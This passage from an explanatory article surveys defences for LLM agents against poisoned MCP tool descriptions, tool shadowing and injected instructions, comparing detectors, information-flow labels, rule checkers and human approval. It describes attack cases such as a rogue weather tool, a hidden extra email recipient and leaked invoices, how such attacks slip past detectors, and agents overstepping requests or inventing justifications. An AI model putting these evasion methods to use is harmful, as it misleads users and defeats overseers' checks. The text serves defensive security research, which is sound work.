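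Attention also suggests, but doesn't prove, which text caused a tool call. The researchers acknowledge that it is "not strictly causal" and that their argument against attackers who try to avoid attracting attention is a heuristic, not a proof. *RouteGuard* (2026), a later detector that also uses signals inside the model, treats attention alone as incomplete evidence.

MindGuard would probably not flag a selection attack. Suppose an agent has an honest weather tool and a rogue one, and calls the rogue one. If the request has a weight of 0.4, the rogue description 0.4 and the honest description 0.2, the honest tool scores 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.25. If the attacker writes a more persuasive description and its weight rises to 1.0, the honest tool's score falls to 0.2 / (0.4 + 1.0), or about 0.14. The lower score makes the call look more normal, although the rogue description had more influence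 on it. Even if MindGuard raised an alarm, it could not identify the rogue tool, because its formula scores only the tools that the agent did not call.

This is an inference from the formula, because MindGuard's tests exclude direct calls to the poisoned tool. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) observes that most defences look for suspicious instructions or departures from the user's task, but an attacker can also change which of several suitable candidates the model prefers. A more accurate measure of influence wouldn't solve this problem, because a description is supposed to influence whether the model chooses its tool.

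### Running the agent without the user's request

Rerunning a choice needs no access to the model's internals. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defends against instructions hidden in tool results, such as web pages and emails. It runs the agent a second time, keeping the tool results but replacing the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the text. If both runs produce nearly the same tool call, the user's request probably did not cause it, and MELON stops the agent.

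The two runs may make the same call at different times, because the original agent often works on the user's task first. MELON therefore stores every call from the second run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It compares meaning rather than exact wording, and for emails it compares the recipient and not the text.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, with 629 attack cases and four styles of injected instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step the attacker wanted.

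| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |

The second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model. With GPT-4o, MELON also raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks (9.28 per cent). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real risks rather than errors, but a user who wrote the to-do list would still see the task fail.

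MELON's test is suited to attacks that would happen whatever the user asked for. It probably wouldn't detect the extra recipient in the metrics example, because without the user's request the agent would have no email to send. A rogue weather tool would also go undetected, since the agent calls it only when someone asks about the weather. Zhu and colleagues did not test either kind of attack. Wang and colleagues adapted MELON to tool descriptions and found that MindGuard performed better, although MindGuard is their own method.

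*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite change, keeping the user's request and rewriting the outside text so that it still supplies facts but has less power to direct the agent. If a call then disappears or changes substantially, it was probably a response to the outside text. In tests on four models, no attack with fixed wording succeeded, and the defence used about twice the usual number of tokens. When attackers knew the defence and could refine their text against it, 6.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82 per cent for other defences. AttriGuard also deals with tool results. Applying the same idea to tool descriptions would mean rewriting the text that the model uses to choose.

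### Paraphrasing the descriptions

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this defence against their own selection attack, *ToolTweak*, which refines a tool's name and description over ten rounds, based on the share of requests for which the tool was chosen. In the defence, the victim model rewrites every description in an objective style before choosing a tool. Each choice was between five tools that did the same job, so an even split would give each tool 20 per cent. The last column shows results when the attacker refined the text against an agent that already used the defence.

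| Model | Original text | Paraphrased text | Attack refined against paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Paraphrasing worked better against a fixed sales pitch added to the end of the description, reducing the share of requests for which Grok chose that tool from 89.4 per cent to 22.7 per cent. It may have worked less well against ToolTweak's text because that text builds the bias into what look like factual claims, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Paraphrasing also left the tools' names unchanged, and Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influence which tool a model chooses.

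The same procedure can test a single choice. If the agent picks a tool far less often after its description is rewritten objectively, the original wording was helping it get picked. If the agent picks it about as often, the wording may still have mattered, because the rewrite may have kept the claim that led the agent to choose the tool.

### What a changed choice proves

To tell whether a tool's description caused a call, an investigator needs to run the request many times with the original description and many times with a neutral one, then compare how often the model picks the tool. A single rerun with the neutral description can wrongly suggest that the original caused the call. For example, if a model picks a certain weather tool 60 per cent of the time however its provider describes it, the model will pick another tool in 40 per cent of single reruns, even though the description had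 no effect.

The order of the tools must also stay the same in both versions, or vary in the same way. Rotating the list, as Blankenstein and colleagues did, can show whether the agent picks a tool wherever it appears or mainly when it comes first.

Deleting a tool's description is a poor way to test whether it caused a call, because the model may avoid the tool simply for lacking a description. Replacing it with a neutral description is fairer, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral. If the model makes the same call after the text is changed, the text may still have influenced the original call. Two tools on the same rogue server can carry the same hidden instruction, so removing one copy may not change the call.

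With enough runs, a clear difference shows that the text influenced the choice, but not that the influence was improper. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction with 24 matched cases. In one, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and either the user or a legitimate banking tool supplies her account number. The user has authorised the same payment both times. The researchers scored each payment by removing one source at a time and measuring how much support for the action fell.

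When the account number came from the tool, the score moved towards the range typical of attacks in all 24 cases with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did. A threshold strict enough to avoid all false alarms caught only 25 per cent of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5 per cent with the other. The researchers built these cases to isolate the problem, so they don't show how often it arises in practice.

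In a further test on 14 complete tasks with conflicting outside text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3 per cent of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9 per cent with it. A signal can therefore reduce harm even if it is a poor guide to what the user authorised.

A correct action can also rest on the wrong evidence. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept a statement's content and position fixed and changed only whether its source was labelled as trusted. The agents' actions differed in only 5.4 per cent of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7 per cent of cases where it supported that evidence.

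### The model's stated reasons

A log of the model's reasoning is easier to collect than attention weights. Even when the model hasn't noticed an attack, an investigator can use the log to decide where to look. If the model writes that it chose a weather tool because its data is verified, the investigator can search the saved context for the description containing this claim, then rerun the choice without it.

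A model's stated reason for a tool call may repeat the attacker's text. In one test in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), an email tool had administrator access, and its description claimed that compliance rules required such access. The model chose this tool in 4 of 10 rounds. If the model had logged a reason, it might well have cited compliance, and a reviewer might have accepted that.

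The reason an agent gives can also leave out what influenced its choice. A model generates its explanation as it does any other text, so the explanation need not match the calculation that selected the tool. He et al. warn that a manipulated model can invent a justification after the fact, and they do not rely on an agent's account of its own actions. A log that doesn't mention a tool's description is therefore weak evidence that the description had no effect.

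### How many alerts would be real

Checking single calls, like checking whole sessions, produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95 per cent of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It then raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts, and

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

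Only 9.5 of about 1,009 alerts are real, which is 0.94 per cent, or roughly one in 106.

The next table applies measured rates to the same 100,000 calls. The MindGuard rows use the clean-context results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. The last row uses a monitor that *GRAD* (2026) tested for comparison. That monitor flagged every attack but also 37.9 per cent of harmless cases. In this row, each case counts as one call, which is a simplification.

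| Detector | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| MindGuard, threshold 0.5 | 9.5 | 1,900 | 0.5% |
| MindGuard, threshold 0.9 | 8.7 | 400 | 2.1% |
| Monitor tested in *GRAD* | 10 | 37,900 | 0.03% |

A detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless call in 10,500 if half its alerts are to be real. None of these tests was large enough to establish such a low rate. MindGuard's best result, on Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, was no false alerts in 479 harmless calls. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 600 false alerts a day.

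A company could first run a detector that takes little compute, then rerun only the calls it flags. In the example, 20 reruns for each alert would take about 20,000 extra model calls a day, compared with 2 million for checking everything. If the reruns kept 90 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain. But this assumes that errors in the two tests are unrelated. An honest description that strongly influences a call could set off both, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

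Grouping alerts by the description flagged as the cause might save more work. Many of the 1,000 false alerts could come from a few legitimate tools whose descriptions mention other tools, and a reviewer could read each description once instead of judging every call.

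## Limiting which tools can be chosen and what they receive

A detector has to pick out a few manipulated calls from thousands of ordinary ones. Other defences limit which tools the model can choose and which data each tool may receive. The same limits apply to every call, so they can work even if nobody notices the manipulation.

### One approved tool for each job

If a company approves one weather tool and the host offers no other, the model never reads a rogue weather tool's description, so a selection attack can't use that description to influence the model's choice.

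Whoever approves the tools then makes the choice. That person can look up the provider and sign a contract with it, whereas a model has only the descriptions to choose from. But a mistake does more harm, because an approved rogue tool receives every request instead of a share. In Microsoft's invoice case, the server that checked bank details was the agent's only tool for that job, and it became harmful after approval.

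Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of approved publishers and servers, turn off the "Allow all" setting on MCP connections, and enable only the tools each agent needs.

For sensitive tasks, developers can hard-code which tool is used. For example, an invoice program could read a supplier's account number from the database and send it directly to the approved server. The model could still explain the result, but it would not choose the server or write the arguments, so no tool description could change either.

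These restrictions make the agent less flexible. If the approved weather service is down or doesn't cover a region, the agent can't switch to another. Developers can name a fallback in code, but only for problems they foresee.

A model can also shorten the list by removing tools that the task doesn't need. Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and it reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. It would probably help less against a selection attack, because a model handling a weather request would have reason to keep a rogue weather tool.

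### Separate sessions

Approving one tool per job doesn't stop tool shadowing. In CrowdStrike's example, the metrics tool and the email tool do different jobs, so a company could approve both. The metrics tool's description can influence the email only if both tools are in the same session. Keeping untrusted servers out of sessions that handle sensitive data prevents this.

The user would then calculate the figures in one session, copy the result by hand into another, and email it from there. The metrics server would still receive any figures it needs for the calculation, so separating the sessions protects only the data that the server doesn't need.

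### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES on this principle. One label lists who may read a piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

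Before a call sends data to a set of recipients R, a program outside the model checks that

R ⊆ readers(data)

Suppose the sales figures in the metrics example carry a label that permits only the finance team to read them. The email has two recipients, a colleague on that team and the attacker. FIDES blocks the email because the attacker isn't a permitted reader, regardless of how the attacker's address got there.

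Another label records whether data comes from a trusted source. FIDES can refuse consequential calls, such as payments, if untrusted data influenced the decision to make them. But anything a language model reads can influence its later output, so after one untrusted email, all its later output would count as untrusted.

FIDES avoids much of this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the main model receives only a placeholder for their text, and the program inserts the text when it makes the call. If the task requires a summary, a second model without tools reads the emails and writes it. The main model can also send the second model a yes-or-no question, and the answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence.

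With the rules switched on, Costa and colleagues found no genuine successful attacks on either FIDES or an ordinary agent, but the rules also reduced the number of tasks completed. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when it was not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules | FIDES, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
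| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. It completes about 34 percentage points fewer than an unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent. Some of the shortfall against the unprotected agent is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

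The perfect security result also depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a plan, and a second model with no tools processes untrusted data. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against security rules. Text in an email can therefore supply a value but can't add a step to the plan.

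*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering and two prompt-based defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Progent* that CaMeL makes the agent less useful and requires developers to change the agent's internal design.

### Rules on tools and arguments

Progent leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a set of rules before it reaches the tool. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool, depending on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

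A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because a planted instruction could influence these proposals, a separate program compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. Only 6 per cent of the proposed changes on AgentDojo did.

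With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark. Shi, He and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. Rules handwritten by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the attack success rate to zero. Progent's protection against selection attacks comes from the list of approved tools. Its developers state that it can't stop preference manipulation, because choosing the attacker's product from several valid options requires no extra permission.

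Progent also doesn't track where data came from. A rule that allows any message to Alice lets the agent send her a private key. FIDES could block that message if the key's label excluded her.

### When the plan itself is poisoned

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent were designed mainly against instructions in the data that tools return. Wang and colleagues, who developed MindGuard, object that a poisoned tool description reaches the model earlier, while it is planning. In their example, a CaMeL rule requires an email's recipient to come from the user. The planning model reads a poisoned description and writes the attacker's address into the plan. CaMeL treats any value written directly into the plan as coming from the user, so the email passes the check.

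This is a worked example that Wang and colleagues did not test, because they left CaMeL out of their experiments. But their reasoning is sound, and the FIDES paper explicitly assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Progent has a similar weakness because the model that writes its rules also reads the tool list.

Whether a rule survives a poisoned plan depends on where the rule gets its information.

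| Rule | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| The recipient must come from the user, and everything in the plan counts as the user's | No |
| The recipient must be on a list that the company keeps outside the model | Yes |
| Only trusted data may influence a payment, and tool descriptions count as trusted | No |
| A model writes the permissions after reading the tool descriptions | Not reliably |
| A person writes a ban in advance, and the model can't change it | Yes |

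Checking that the address appears in what the user wrote could fix CaMeL's email rule. The check would block the attacker's address, but it would also block the correct one if the user had written only "email my manager". In that case, the program would need a trusted address book.

FIDES could instead label descriptions from outside providers as untrusted, which its formal model permits. Everything the language model wrote after reading one would also be untrusted, so FIDES would refuse every consequential call in that session. For a session that needs such calls, this would have much the same effect as removing the server.

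Rules outside the model limit the damage but don't ensure that the agent does what the user intended. If the rules allow five colleagues to read the sales figures, a poisoned tool description can still make the agent send the figures to the wrong colleague.

### Tools that remember

A label can also be wrong because a tool keeps data from earlier calls. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested this on CaMeL's interpreter in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. A tool received a private email in one call and returned its text in a later one. CaMeL labelled the later result public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked an attempt to send the email directly. The test required the person setting up CaMeL to have declared that the tool had no side effects, and a rogue provider might well claim this.

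The same researchers built a malicious MCP tool for text recognition that had a valid signature. It saved documents from earlier calls and added them to its next request to an approved address. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that restricts which files and addresses a local server can use, blocked transfers to an unapproved address when its network controls were on. But it missed the hidden documents in every trial because they went to an approved address.

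Aun and colleagues' defence runs each call in temporary copies of the tool. Each copy receives only the data that its destination is allowed to see, and the system deletes the copy afterwards. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives leaked in 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of runs. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. They wrote the attacks themselves, so an independent test might find gaps.

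This method can't copy a remote server because the server's code runs elsewhere. For remote servers, the system assumes that any reply may contain everything the server could have stored. In one test, this stopped the leaks but also blocked three public posts by a legitimate tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked one.

### The invoice case, field by field

In the invoice case, the company could save its own schema for the bank-details tool that allows only two fields, the supplier's name and the account number. The host would then reject the added invoice summary without judging whether it was suspicious. The host has to use the saved schema because the provider could add a field to the provider's version.

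| What the agent sends | Strict schema | Rule on recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Account number to the bank-details server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Invoice summary in a new field | Refused | Refused |
| Invoice summary in a permitted free-text field | Allowed | Refused, if the label survives |
| Whole contract to a document converter | Allowed | Depends on whether the company trusts the converter |

A free-text notes field weakens the schema because the summary would pass validation as text. A 100-character limit would allow roughly one invoice per call, but an attacker could spread the summary over thirty calls.

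A rule that limits which servers may receive data applies whichever field the data is in. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes labelling everything an MCP server returns and checking each argument against the receiving server's clearance. The invoices would carry a label that bars sending them to the bank-details server. The description's claim that the summary helps to detect fraud wouldn't affect the check. *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, explicitly prevents a model's explanation from removing a label.

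Keeping the label attached is difficult. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested an MCP-style system that checks labels when data moves between tools. Once the model had read a document in full, it could copy the text into an ordinary argument without the label. Returning a reference to the document instead of its text prevented this, as long as the model couldn't get the text another way. A system could instead label everything the model writes after reading the invoices, but it would then block the account number as well.

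Someone also has to supply the labels. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) says that MCP's annotations are optional and too limited for this, and proposes mandatory labels for confidentiality and trust. These would help with a company's own tools but not with a rogue provider's.

Rules about content don't work for a document converter. It needs the whole contract, so the company can't remove fields, shorten the text or refuse to send sensitive data without preventing the conversion. The company can only restrict who receives the contract, either by sending it to a provider it trusts or by running a converter on its own machine without network access. If the company approves a rogue remote converter, the provider gets the contract.

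### Asking a person to approve the call

Human approval can catch calls that fixed rules allow, but only if the dialog gives the user enough information to judge the call. It should name the server and its provider, list every recipient, including blind copies, and show every argument in full. By default, however, ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask for permission without giving any context, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

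Even a complete dialog won't reveal a selection attack unless the user knows which provider to expect.

People often approve calls without reading them closely. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

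Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Still, an extra email address is probably harder to notice than a clearly dangerous command. The automatic check is a classifier, so unlike fixed rules, it has to recognise a harmful action.

Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on a model's review, and others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

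The group with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group asked to approve each action. Users with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked. The agent overstepped without an attacker, so the study shows how people use permissions rather than how well they resist deception.

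Many users turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found automatic approval in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. A host also should not treat repeated approval as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

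Users might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although people may reject a plan for reasons other than safety. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions such as sharing data outside the company. In the metrics example, the host could ask for approval only when an email was addressed to someone the user hadn't mentioned, and show the attacker's address at the top of the dialog.
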